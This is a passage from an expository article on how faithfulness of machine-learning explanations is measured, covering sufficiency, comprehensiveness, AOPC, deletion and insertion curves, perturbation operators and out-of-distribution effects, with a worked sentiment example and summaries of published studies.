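# Faithfulness metrics for explanations: sufficiency, AOPC and the choice of reference classifier

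## What a faithfulness score is meant to measure

A faithfulness score estimates how accurately an explanation represents what a machine-learning model did to reach a particular output. The best-known scores are sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For each of them, a researcher removes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, or keeps only those parts, then runs a model on what is left and records how much the output changes.

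### Classifiers and their explanations

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes by giving each class a probability. Given the film review "Slow to start, but the acting is superb", a sentiment classifier might return 0.92 for "positive" and 0.08 for "negative". The class with the highest probability is the predicted class. (A chest X-ray network that checks for several diseases at once gives each disease a separate probability.) Each explanation discussed here is for a single prediction, such as why this review was classified as positive.

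These explanations take two forms. One is an attribution, which gives every input feature, such as a word or a pixel, an importance score. For the review, it might assign 0.70 to "superb", 0.15 to "acting", −0.20 to "slow" and something near zero to the rest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the features. There are dozens of ways to compute an attribution. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to very small changes in each feature. LIME, a widely used alternative, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. For images, an attribution is usually shown as a heatmap or saliency map, which colours the picture by importance.

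A rationale selects a subset of the input as the basis of the output, without scoring the features within it. For the review, the rationale is the words "acting" and "superb". An attribution becomes a rationale when only a set number of its top-scoring features are kept. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the supporting passages, sets that number for each dataset to the average length of the human-marked rationales.

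### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have one without the other.

For example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from different American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so anything in an image that identifies the hospital is also a clue to the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone placed a pneumonia case above a non-case 86% of the time. A network trained to recognise the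 hospital system was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Within Mount Sinai, the emergency department's images carried distinctive text noting the use of a portable scanner. A network separated them from the inpatient images without error, and the two groups of patients had different rates of pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues warn that a diagnostic network could learn to exploit marks like these. Suppose one has, and it diagnoses pneumonia from the scanner label while its explanation highlights a cloudy patch in the lower left lung. A radiologist will find the explanation plausible, since pneumonia looks like that, but it is unfaithful to how the network reached the diagnosis. A map that highlighted the label in the corner would seem absurd to the same radiologist, but it would be faithful. It would also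 be far more useful, because it would expose a fault that will matter as soon as the hospital buys new scanners. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that does harm if it is persuasive but unfaithful.

Recent measurements show that readers can learn little from how an explanation looks. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, evaluated 303,768 decisions from each of two X-ray classifiers, at the hospital that supplied the training data and at sites in California and Hanoi. They scored each saliency map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, then tested whether that score separated correct positive findings from false alarms. For one of the classifiers, it did no better than chance at the training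 hospital (0.484, where 0.5 is chance) and somewhat better in Hanoi (0.618). Adding the score to an error detector built on the model's own confidence never improved the detector by more than 0.011. The experiment tested whether the diagnoses were right, not whether the maps were faithful, and a faithful map of a bad decision may well look odd. But the results give hospitals little reason to expect that they can catch errors by checking whether the heatmap falls in a sensible place.

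### The missing answer key

We could check an explanation directly if we knew independently which features a network had used, but nobody knows this for large networks. The network in the pneumonia study had 6,963,081 parameters, and Zech and colleagues describe the available methods for finding out what drives its predictions, such as heatmaps, as inexact. The methods that might identify the features are the same ones that need checking.

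People cannot label the correct explanation by hand. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Passages marked by human annotators record what a person would rely on, so agreement with them measures plausibility. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from handwriting recognition. A heatmap that covers the whole of a handwritten "3" looks reasonable, but it doesn't mark the gaps on the left that distinguish the digit from an "8". The heatmap has to show what the classifier relies on, whether or not that matches anyone's intuition.

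Comparing explanation methods with one another doesn't show which explanation is right either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. Some of the disagreement is because the methods define importance differently, but a user who wants to know which words mattered still has no way to choose between the conflicting lists.

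Evaluators still lack true explanations to compare a method's output with. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) attributes the difficulty of evaluating the evaluation methods themselves to this gap. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) responds to it by constructing artificial cases in which the right answer is known. These cases are valuable for testing, but they don't supply the right answer for the network that a bank or a hospital actually runs.

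Removal tests are used in place of the key. An explanation is a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and anyone with access to the model can test it. Samek and colleagues, who believed they were the first to ask how to judge heatmaps objectively, divided each image into small squares and ranked the squares by the heatmap. They overwrote the squares with random pixel values, most important first, and recorded how quickly the classifier's score for its predicted class fell. They judged the heatmap better if the score fell more steeply than when squares were overwritten in random order. The same reasoning applies to the film review. If deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.92 to 0.40, the word mattered. If the probability stays at 0.91, either the word did not matter or something else in the sentence was enough by itself to support the prediction.

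That last possibility is why researchers use two tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so a low value is good. A rationale can score well on one test and badly on the other. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, of which the annotator had marked one. The marked attack alone preserved the classifier's prediction completely, but removing it changed the probability by only 0.001 because the other attack remained.

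A faithfulness score is still only a proxy for faithfulness. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis on evaluating explanations, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats sufficiency and comprehensiveness as specific diagnostic tests to be read alongside other properties of an explanation, because removing parts of the input can distort it and each test measures only one kind of dependence.

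### Four choices inside every score

Before a removal test can produce a number, somebody has to settle four things.

1. The explanation to be scored. For an attribution this includes how many of the top features count as important, or in what order to remove them.
2. The perturbation operator, which is the rule for what replaces a removed feature. DeYoung and colleagues delete words outright; Samek and colleagues fill in random pixels. Other studies of text substitute a mask token, a placeholder symbol that some language models meet during training.
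3. The reference classifier, which is the model whose outputs go into the score.
4. The rule that turns changes in output into one number. It may be a single drop in probability or, as in AOPC, an average over many steps of removal.

The explanation is only one of the four, yet people commonly read the result as a property of the explanation alone. A poor score may mean that the explanation is unfaithful, that the perturbation operator produced a garbled input, or that the reference classifier relies on so many words that no short rationale could do well.

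In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) hold the model fixed and break a score into three parts: the altered inputs, the rule for assessing the model's response to each, and the method of combining the assessments. They recast eight published criteria in this form and prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. In their view, neither measure is faulty. A rationale can mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the prediction". The highlighted text doesn't show which is meant, so choosing a score also means choosing an interpretation.

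The reference classifier is usually the explained model, meaning the model whose output the explanation is about. This is natural because the question concerns that model, and the experiments on heatmaps and *ERASER*'s comparison of attribution methods use a single network in both roles. The arithmetic doesn't require this, however. Carton and colleagues scored rationales written by people, which have no explained model, so they had to use outside classifiers. They used four, ranging from logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of word evidence, to RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model. RoBERTa was the most accurate, yet on five of six datasets it gave the same rationales worse sufficiency than the simpler logistic regression and random forest models did. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) combines the outputs of different models in a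 single score, using probabilities from models trained separately on the rationales from cancer reports, on the full reports and on the reports with the rationales removed.

### What people use the scores for

The oldest use of a faithfulness score is to rank explanation methods. The researcher keeps the model, the operator and the rule fixed and changes only the explanation. Samek and colleagues compared three ways of making heatmaps on three image collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network to the pixels, scored best on all three. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME and gradients with attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. Attention agreed with the human annotators better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness,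 the removal test, on all seven. A researcher who chose between the two by agreement with annotators would usually have picked the one that did worse on comprehensiveness. Specialised fields still use the scores to compare methods. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies rescaled versions of both measures to methods that extract rationales from European Court of Human Rights cases. As the title says, legal experts disagreed with the techniques.

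Researchers also rank models by how explainable they are, using the same explanation method for each. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC across models, several of them to support a claim that a training method makes a model more interpretable. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness to test whether removing attention layers from a language model makes explanations of its outputs less faithful. In such comparisons, the reference classifier changes along with the explained model, so a difference in scores may not come from the explanations. Edin and colleagues consider the conclusions of the eleven studies unsafe for that reason.

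The most demanding use of a faithfulness score is to audit a single explanation. A doctor wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medical evidence, and a developer wants to know whether an error came from a spurious feature. In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues point out that, under the official interpretation of the rules, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using attribution to select the reasons. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) warns that auditors and regulators bear part of the risk when explanation methods contradict one another. An average over five thousand images can rank two heatmap methods even if many of the individual scores are unreliable, but the auditor of a refused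 loan has only one score, for the reasons given to one applicant.

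## How sufficiency, comprehensiveness and AOPC are computed

AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) is the oldest of the three metrics and was first used on images. Samek and colleagues overwrite the regions of an image one at a time, in the order given by a heatmap. They keep the ranking fixed and leave each region overwritten when they move to the next. The perturbation curve plots the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted against the number of regions overwritten. AOPC measures the area between this curve and its starting level. The area is large if the heatmap has found the regions that the classifier depends on, because overwriting them makes the score fall steeply.

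### The perturbation curve for images

For a single image, the formula is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], with k running from 0 to L

x₀ is the intact image, xₖ is the image after k regions have been overwritten, L is the total number of regions overwritten, and f is the classifier's score for the predicted class. Samek and colleagues average the result over a collection of images. The divisor is L + 1, although only L regions are overwritten, because the sum includes a term for k = 0, which compares the intact image with itself and is always zero. Dividing by L + 1 instead of L lowers the result by about one per cent with a hundred steps, but by much more with the handful of steps common in work on text. The score f need not be a probability. In an appendix, Samek and colleagues take it from the network's last linear layer, where values can exceed 1, so AOPC can too.

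They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. Each region measured 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image, so 100 steps destroyed 15.7% of it. Because the filling was random, they ran the whole process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They compared a random ordering of the regions with three kinds of heatmap: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP); sensitivity analysis, a gradient method; and deconvolution, which projects the network's output back onto the image by roughly reversing its operations.

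LRP performed best on all three collections, followed by deconvolution, which scored well above the random ordering. Sensitivity analysis did worse than the random ordering on SUN397. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which had learned from MIT Places images and was unfamiliar with SUN397, so training had done little to shape its responses to small changes in SUN397 images. On MIT Places, sensitivity analysis beat the random ordering, at least in the early steps.

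The random ordering matters because the raw area depends on the images as well as the heatmap. In a cluttered scene, evidence for the class is almost everywhere, so overwriting any region lowers the class score somewhat, and a good heatmap can outperform the random ordering by less. The gap between the heatmaps and the random ordering was much smaller on both scene collections than on ILSVRC2012.

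All five researchers had also helped to invent LRP, the winning method. They reply that the test is based only on the assumption that a good heatmap ranks the relevant regions first, whereas LRP is based on a separate principle, that total relevance stays the same as it passes back from layer to layer. Their reply is fair to a limited extent, since the AOPC formula doesn't use that principle.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

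DeYoung and colleagues adapted the idea to text. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text x, and r for the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Every term uses the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text. If the model classified the full review as positive, both formulas use the probability of "positive", even if the model would classify the shortened text as negative.

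These formulas score a rationale of a single length, and a different cut-off may give a different result. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also compute both scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words). They combine the five results with the same kind of average that Samek and colleagues used, and also call it AOPC. Their formula again counts the untouched text as a step, so it divides the sum of five drops by six. Even if removing the tokens took the probability from 1 to 0 at all five cut-offs, the comprehensiveness score would be only 0.83.

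On the film reviews in *ERASER*, which average 774 tokens, the smallest bin holds about 8 tokens and the largest about 387. LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, while randomly assigned importance scores, averaged over ten runs, gave 0.058 and 0.330. Removing the words LIME selected therefore weakened the prediction far more than removing random words, and keeping only those words preserved it far better. Gradients scored 0.142 and 0.112, and attention weights 0.129 and 0.097. On sufficiency, all three methods beat the random baseline by more than 0.2 but lie within 0.02 of one another, so there is little reason to prefer any of them on that score.

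The baseline also shows when a method does no better than random scoring. On FEVER, where the model checks claims against Wikipedia text, attention weights and random scores both had a sufficiency of 0.122, which compares well with the figures for film reviews. Their comprehensiveness was nearly the same (0.037 for attention weights and 0.034 for random scores). On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the random baseline's 0.487.

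Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree, using a small example with four features and a model that assigns probability 1 to its answer on the full input. A rationale made up of features 2 and 3 has a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75. For features 3 and 4, the scores are 0.70 and 0.95. Features 2 and 3 are therefore better on sufficiency, where lower is better, but worse on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

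### A worked example

In this invented example, a sentiment classifier gives "The film was truly wonderful" a 0.90 probability of being positive. An attribution ranks the words from most to least important: "wonderful", "truly", "film", "was", "The". The table shows what happens when the words are removed one by one, in that order and in reverse.

| Words removed | Most important first: text left | Probability | Drop | Least important first: text left | Probability | Drop |
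|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The film was truly wonderful | 0.90 | 0.00 | The film was truly wonderful | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1 | The film was truly | 0.50 | 0.40 | film was truly wonderful | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2 | The film was | 0.42 | 0.48 | film truly wonderful | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 3 | The was | 0.40 | 0.50 | truly wonderful | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 4 | The | 0.40 | 0.50 | wonderful | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 5 | (nothing) | 0.40 | 0.50 | (nothing) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

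For the single-word rationale "wonderful", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the rationale does well on both metrics.

Edin and colleagues define AOPC as the average drop over every removal, one word at a time until none is left. Comprehensiveness is this average with the most important words going first, and sufficiency is the same average in the reverse order:

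AOPC comprehensiveness = (0.40 + 0.48 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 5 = 0.476

AOPC sufficiency = (0.00 + 0.00 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.50) / 5 = 0.124

Four-fifths of the sufficiency figure comes from the last step, when no words are left. The classifier gives an empty sentence a probability of 0.40, so that step adds 0.10 to the average for any ordering of the words. The figure therefore depends partly on how the classifier treats an empty input, which is unrelated to the explanation.

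In their appendix, Samek and colleagues define the area between the perturbation curves as the average gap between the scores under the two orders. Here it is 0.476 − 0.124 = 0.352, and larger values are better. They introduced it to compare ways of overwriting a region, but it is also used to score explanations. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for multimodal models that read documents, derives it from AOPC and also computes AOPC with a random order.

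### Deletion and insertion curves

In work on images, the same measurements often go by other names. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests, deletion and insertion, along with an explanation method that hides random parts of an image thousands of times and credits the pixels that were visible when the class probability was high. Deletion sets pixels to zero in order of importance until the whole image is black, plots the class probability against the fraction removed, and takes the area under the curve, where a small area is good. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

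On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet50 network, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, against 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. RISE also led on the other network tested, though its deletion score there was only slightly better than LIME's (0.098 against 0.101). As with LRP, the winning method and the test were designed by the same people.

Deletion measures the area under the curve, while AOPC measures the area over it. Shanklin and colleagues note that the two areas add up to the starting score, provided that both use the same steps and weights. In the worked example, joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion area of 0.474, which leaves 0.90 − 0.474 = 0.426 above the curve. For explanations of one prediction, ranking by smallest deletion area therefore gives the same order as ranking by largest area over the curve. Across different predictions the two rankings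 can differ, because a classifier that was unsure from the start will have a small deletion area however poor the explanation.

Insertion corresponds to sufficiency. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, points out in its online catalogue of evaluation metrics that adding the most relevant features first is equivalent to deleting the least relevant first. So reading the right-hand side of the table from the bottom up gives the insertion curve, which starts at 0.40 for an empty sentence, rises to 0.80 when "wonderful" is added, and then goes through 0.88 to 0.90. The insertion area is 0.826. The equivalence requires both curves to use the same blank input at the empty end. Petsiuk and colleagues use black for deletion and a blur for insertion, so their two tests do not correspond exactly to AOPC comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

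*Making Sense of Dependence*, a 2022 paper that proposes an attribution method called HSIC, describes how deletion and insertion can favor different explanation methods. Deletion starts from the real image, so its early inputs still resemble that image, and a sharply focused map does well because it removes the key evidence at once. Insertion starts far from any real image, and a more spread-out map does well because it also adds secondary evidence. The paper reports that HSIC does best on deletion while RISE does very well on insertion, and it recommends deletion as the better test. Staying close to the real image is a good reason to prefer deletion, but it applies mainly to the early part of the curve, since a full deletion curve also ends at a blank image.

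### Why published numbers may not match

Two papers can both report a sufficiency of 0.9 and mean opposite things. Carton and colleagues reverse the sign so that higher is better, and they don't allow the drop to go below zero:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r))

On this scale the rationale "wonderful" scores 0.90 instead of 0.10. Sun's thesis reprints, in consecutive chapters, two of her first-author papers that interpret sufficiency in opposite directions. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) treats higher sufficiency as better, while *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) treats lower as better. *DocXEval* computes sufficiency by adding features back to a blank input, as in an insertion test, but treats a lower score as better.

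Papers also differ in what they measure. Sun and colleagues record only whether the predicted label changes, not how far its probability drops. In the worked example, when the least important words are removed first, "positive" remains the more likely label until the last word is removed, so four of the five steps preserve it and sufficiency is 0.80. Removing "wonderful" leaves the probability at exactly 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.80 or 1.00 depending on how the software breaks the tie. The 2025 framework for highlight explanations uses the logarithm of the probability, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 counts as much as one from 0.90 to 0.45, and scores can exceed 1.

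The amount removed varies even more. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that insertion and deletion tests usually cover every pixel, but that some studies stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. The framework for highlight explanations uses the top one to five tokens in short texts and the top 1% to 5% in long ones. It always keeps at least one token when it computes sufficiency, so the average never includes the empty input. For the five-word sentence, excluding the empty input is enough to lower sufficiency from 0.124 to 0.024.

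Percentage cut-offs are hard to apply to short texts. One per cent of a five-word sentence is a twentieth of a word. If fractions round up, DeYoung and colleagues' five bins contain 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3 words, and their formula gives a comprehensiveness of 2.10 / 6 = 0.35. ferret, a software library for computing such scores, takes a plain average that leaves out the untouched text and any rationale that repeats the one before it. With the same cut-offs and rounding, it would average only the drops for one word and for three, and return 0.45.

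The table below applies several of these conventions to the same classifier, sentence and ranking of words.

| Convention | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Top word only | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Top word only, sufficiency reversed and clipped | 0.40 | 0.90 (higher is better) |
| Average over five removals | 0.476 | 0.124 |
| The same, with the untouched sentence as a sixth step | 0.397 | 0.103 |
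| Area with points joined by straight lines | 0.426 | 0.074 |
| Average over the top one to five words, never an empty input for sufficiency | 0.476 | 0.024 |
| Average over five removals, natural logarithm of probability | 0.757 | 0.190 |
| Average over five removals, share of labels changed or preserved | 0.80 or 1.00 | 0.80 (higher is better) |

Some of these differences can't affect a comparison made within one study. Dividing by six instead of five shrinks every explanation's score by the same proportion, and a reader can undo a reversed sign. Counting labels, taking logarithms or stopping after the first few words can change which explanation scores best, because each weights parts of the curve differently. A reader comparing figures from different papers needs the formula, the steps and the treatment of the empty input, because the metric's name doesn't specify them.

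### What a negative score means

Comprehensiveness is a drop in probability, and it is negative when the model becomes more confident without the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. One likely cause is that the explanation included words that counted against the predicted class.

When sufficiency is below zero, the model is more confident on the rationale alone than on the full text. This may be harmless. In the review "Slow to start, but the acting is superb", keeping only "acting" and "superb" removes the complaint, so the probability of "positive" could well rise above its original 0.92.

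A more negative sufficiency may not be better, although the rule "lower is better" implies that it is. The two lowest sufficiency scores in *ERASER*'s comparison are −0.154, for LIME on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and −0.138, for gradients on reports of medical trials. But the classifiers were weak on both datasets, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.471 and 0.429, and on the medical reports even randomly chosen words scored −0.026. The scores may be negative simply because the model grows more confident when it sees less text. ferret's code treats lower sufficiency as better and allows values down to −1, yet it lists 0 as the best value.

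Clipping resolves the puzzle but discards some information. Carton and colleagues argue that sufficiency should not rise above 1 on their reversed scale, however good the rationale is, and they found similar trends with and without the limit. Another approach uses the absolute size of the change, so that a rise in probability counts as much as a fall. Shanklin and colleagues include it among their eight criteria as "prediction gap on important features". The choice matters most when a study averages over many texts. If removing the rationale lowers the probability by 0.30 in one text and raises it by 0.30 in another, the average comprehensiveness is 0 with signed drops, 0.15 with clipping and 0.30 with absolute changes.

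## What replaces the removed input

The formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the model's output on an input with some parts missing, but most classifiers can't process an input with missing values. An image network needs a value for every pixel, so a researcher who removes a region has to fill it with something. A text network can process a shorter sentence, so researchers can delete words outright, but they can also replace them with one of several substitutes.

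The choice of replacement affects what the score means. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three senses in which a set of features can be sufficient. The prediction may hold when the other features are set to one fixed value, with high probability when they are drawn from some distribution, or for every value they can take within a limited range. The same set can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that certain words are sufficient is incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the other words.

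### Noise, colour and blur in images

Samek and colleagues discuss the choice of replacement in an appendix. Ideally, a perturbation operator destroys the information in a region without adding structure, disturbing the image's statistics or moving the image far from those the network was trained on. These aims conflict, so the researchers compared four compromises.

| Operator | What goes into the region | What it leaves behind |
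|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Random colours, all equally likely | Nothing from the region, and not even a natural mix of colours |
| Dirichlet noise | Random colours from a distribution that resembles real images | A natural mix of colours |
| Constant | The average colour at each pixel's position across all images | What images usually show there, such as bright sky near the top |
| Blur | The region's own pixels, smoothed | Local colours and coarse shapes from this image |

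They tried all four on the SUN397 scenes with LRP heatmaps, and measured the area between the score curves for removing the most important regions first and the least important regions first. Blurring failed to remove the information, because the classifier's score stayed fairly flat even when the most important regions were blurred first. The constant colour didn't lower the score abruptly either. Both kinds of noise produced a much larger area between the curves. The main experiments use uniform noise, on the reasoning that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways reduces the score.

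However, noise also lowered the score faster than the milder operators did when the least important regions were removed first, and some of that decline probably reflects the damage done by the noise. The comparison also assumes that LRP ranked the regions correctly. If it did not, the operator with the largest area would not necessarily be the best one.

"Mean colour" can refer to different operators. Samek and colleagues average over many images, but a researcher can also fill each segment of an image with that segment's own average. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) finds that this hides less from the classifier than filling every segment with one fixed colour, such as black or pink. The gap grows as the segments get smaller, because a small segment is nearly uniform and its average almost reproduces it. Using a finer grid to make the test more precise can therefore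 weaken it.

### Deleting and masking words

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five operators for removing a word from text, for example "truly" from "The film was truly wonderful".

- Deletion closes the gap and gives "The film was wonderful", so "wonderful" moves from fifth place to fourth.
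- A mask token holds the fourth place open. Models such as BERT meet this token in pretraining, when they learn to guess hidden words, but normally not when they learn the task itself.
- A zero embedding puts zeros in place of the list of numbers that represents "truly" inside the network.
- Attention masking stops the network from drawing on the word at all. Unlike deletion, it leaves the other words in their original positions.
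- A generated filling comes from a language model, which proposes likely words for the gap, such as "really" or "not". The researcher averages the classifier's outputs over several proposals. Hase and colleagues call this marginalizing.

Deleting words leaves no sign that anything is missing, while mask tokens show where words were removed and how many. Filling the gap with words generated by a language model gives the most natural sentence, but it can restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. If the language model replaces "truly" with "really", the output will hardly change, whether or not the classifier relied on "truly".

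### Lost evidence or a strange input

A classifier's output may fall after a removal because the classifier has lost evidence, or because the altered input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the classifier responds to it erratically. The score doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out parts of the image unrelated to the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A comprehensiveness test on this scan would give a good score to an explanation that marked those irrelevant parts as important.

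They call the effect missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and randomly masked inputs. Some shift towards "healthy" is reasonable, since a random mask sometimes covers the tumour. But the shift persisted when they left the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, unmasked.

The same problem occurs with photographs. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deleted randomly chosen pixels, blurred them or filled them with the mean colour. They show cases in which the networks changed their predictions even though most of the picture was still visible. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds a random-noise case to a comparison of image attribution methods and concludes that the loss of information and the strangeness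 of the altered image both lower the classifier's score.

Cohen and colleagues then tested whether the usual metrics can distinguish real attributions from random maps. They scored several attribution methods and a random map on each of four networks, rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, and measured the distance between the average score and the random map's score. With mean-colour filling, the distance was only 0.07 on AlexNet and 0.10 on VGG. With deletion, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.32 across the four networks. With blurring, it was 0.20 on AlexNet but more than 0.40 on VGG and ResNet. On the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, blurring and mean-colour filling both separated the real methods from the random map well.

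The distance on VGG is 0.10 with one operator and 0.42 with another. The networks and attribution methods were the same for every operator, so the operator must account for much of the difference. A small distance alone doesn't prove that the test is at fault, because some attribution methods may be little better than random.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found a similar result in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They evaluated explanations with a deletion test, where a smaller area under the curve is better. When black patches replaced the removed input, a random order scored 0.355 and the six explanation methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test could barely distinguish any of them from chance. With attention masking, the random order scored 0.512 and the explanation methods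 scored between 0.336 and 0.447 across methods and analyses.

The black patches had a pixel value outside the range of the test scans. A score of 0.355 is close to one third, the average for a three-class model whose output no longer depends on the image. This suggests that the black patches disrupted the network's predictions almost at once, whichever part of the scan they covered.

Poolpol and colleagues also report that the ranking of the methods depends on the operator. Gradient Attention Rollout came first with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones, but the two were close, with overlapping confidence intervals, so this change of order is weak evidence. The collapse of the gap between real and random orderings is much stronger evidence.

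An input can also differ from the classifier's training data before anyone alters it. Samek and colleagues used the same classifier for SUN397 and MIT Places, but it was trained only on MIT Places. They think this explains why gradient heatmaps scored worse than a random order on SUN397 but not on MIT Places. LRP and deconvolution suffered less, which they attribute to those explanations being more global.

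This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, for example by training a classifier on SUN397. If it is right, the same method can pass or fail on the same network depending on where the test images come from. It also complicates their comparison of operators, which they ran on SUN397, where the images differed from the classifier's training images even before any input was removed.

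### Training the explained model on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues accept that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but reject the usual account of why. They argue that, for a single trained model, a drop is clearly caused by replacing the features. For the altered input to have been familiar, the model would have needed different training, which would have made it a different model.

Their own objection is based on readers' expectation that an explanation reflects what the model learned from data. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the task's training data. That output depends largely on the model's initial weights and training settings, so the importance scores do too. The scores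 accurately describe how this network responds to a mask token, which few readers want to know.

To compare the operators, Hase and colleagues trained ten models for each combination of two architectures (BERT and RoBERTa) and two datasets (SNLI, on whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, on film reviews). They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. The choice of tokens didn't depend on the operator, so they took a larger fall to mean that the operator had produced stranger inputs.

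Attention masking and the mask token did best. The better of the two led the third-best operator by a maximum that ranged from 1.61 to 5.48 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Generated filling was regularly more than 10 points behind the best operator, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text.

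Part of that last gap may come from the number of masks used. The *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”* reports taking a majority vote over ten random masks per text for the other operators, but using only one mask for generated filling, which was over ten times slower. Ten masks give the classifier more chances to receive the important words. A fluent filling can also change the meaning of a text, in which case a changed prediction is correct. Accuracy is a useful guide to strangeness for the simpler operators, but less so for generated filling.

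Changing the model worked better than any of the operators. In Hase and colleagues' Counterfactual Training, each training text appears twice with the same label, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left. These models were up to 22.9 points more accurate on reduced texts, and the differences between operators almost disappeared. On full texts, accuracy fell by about 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

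The faithfulness scores changed a good deal. The table shows three explanation methods on SNLI. Anchors searches for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

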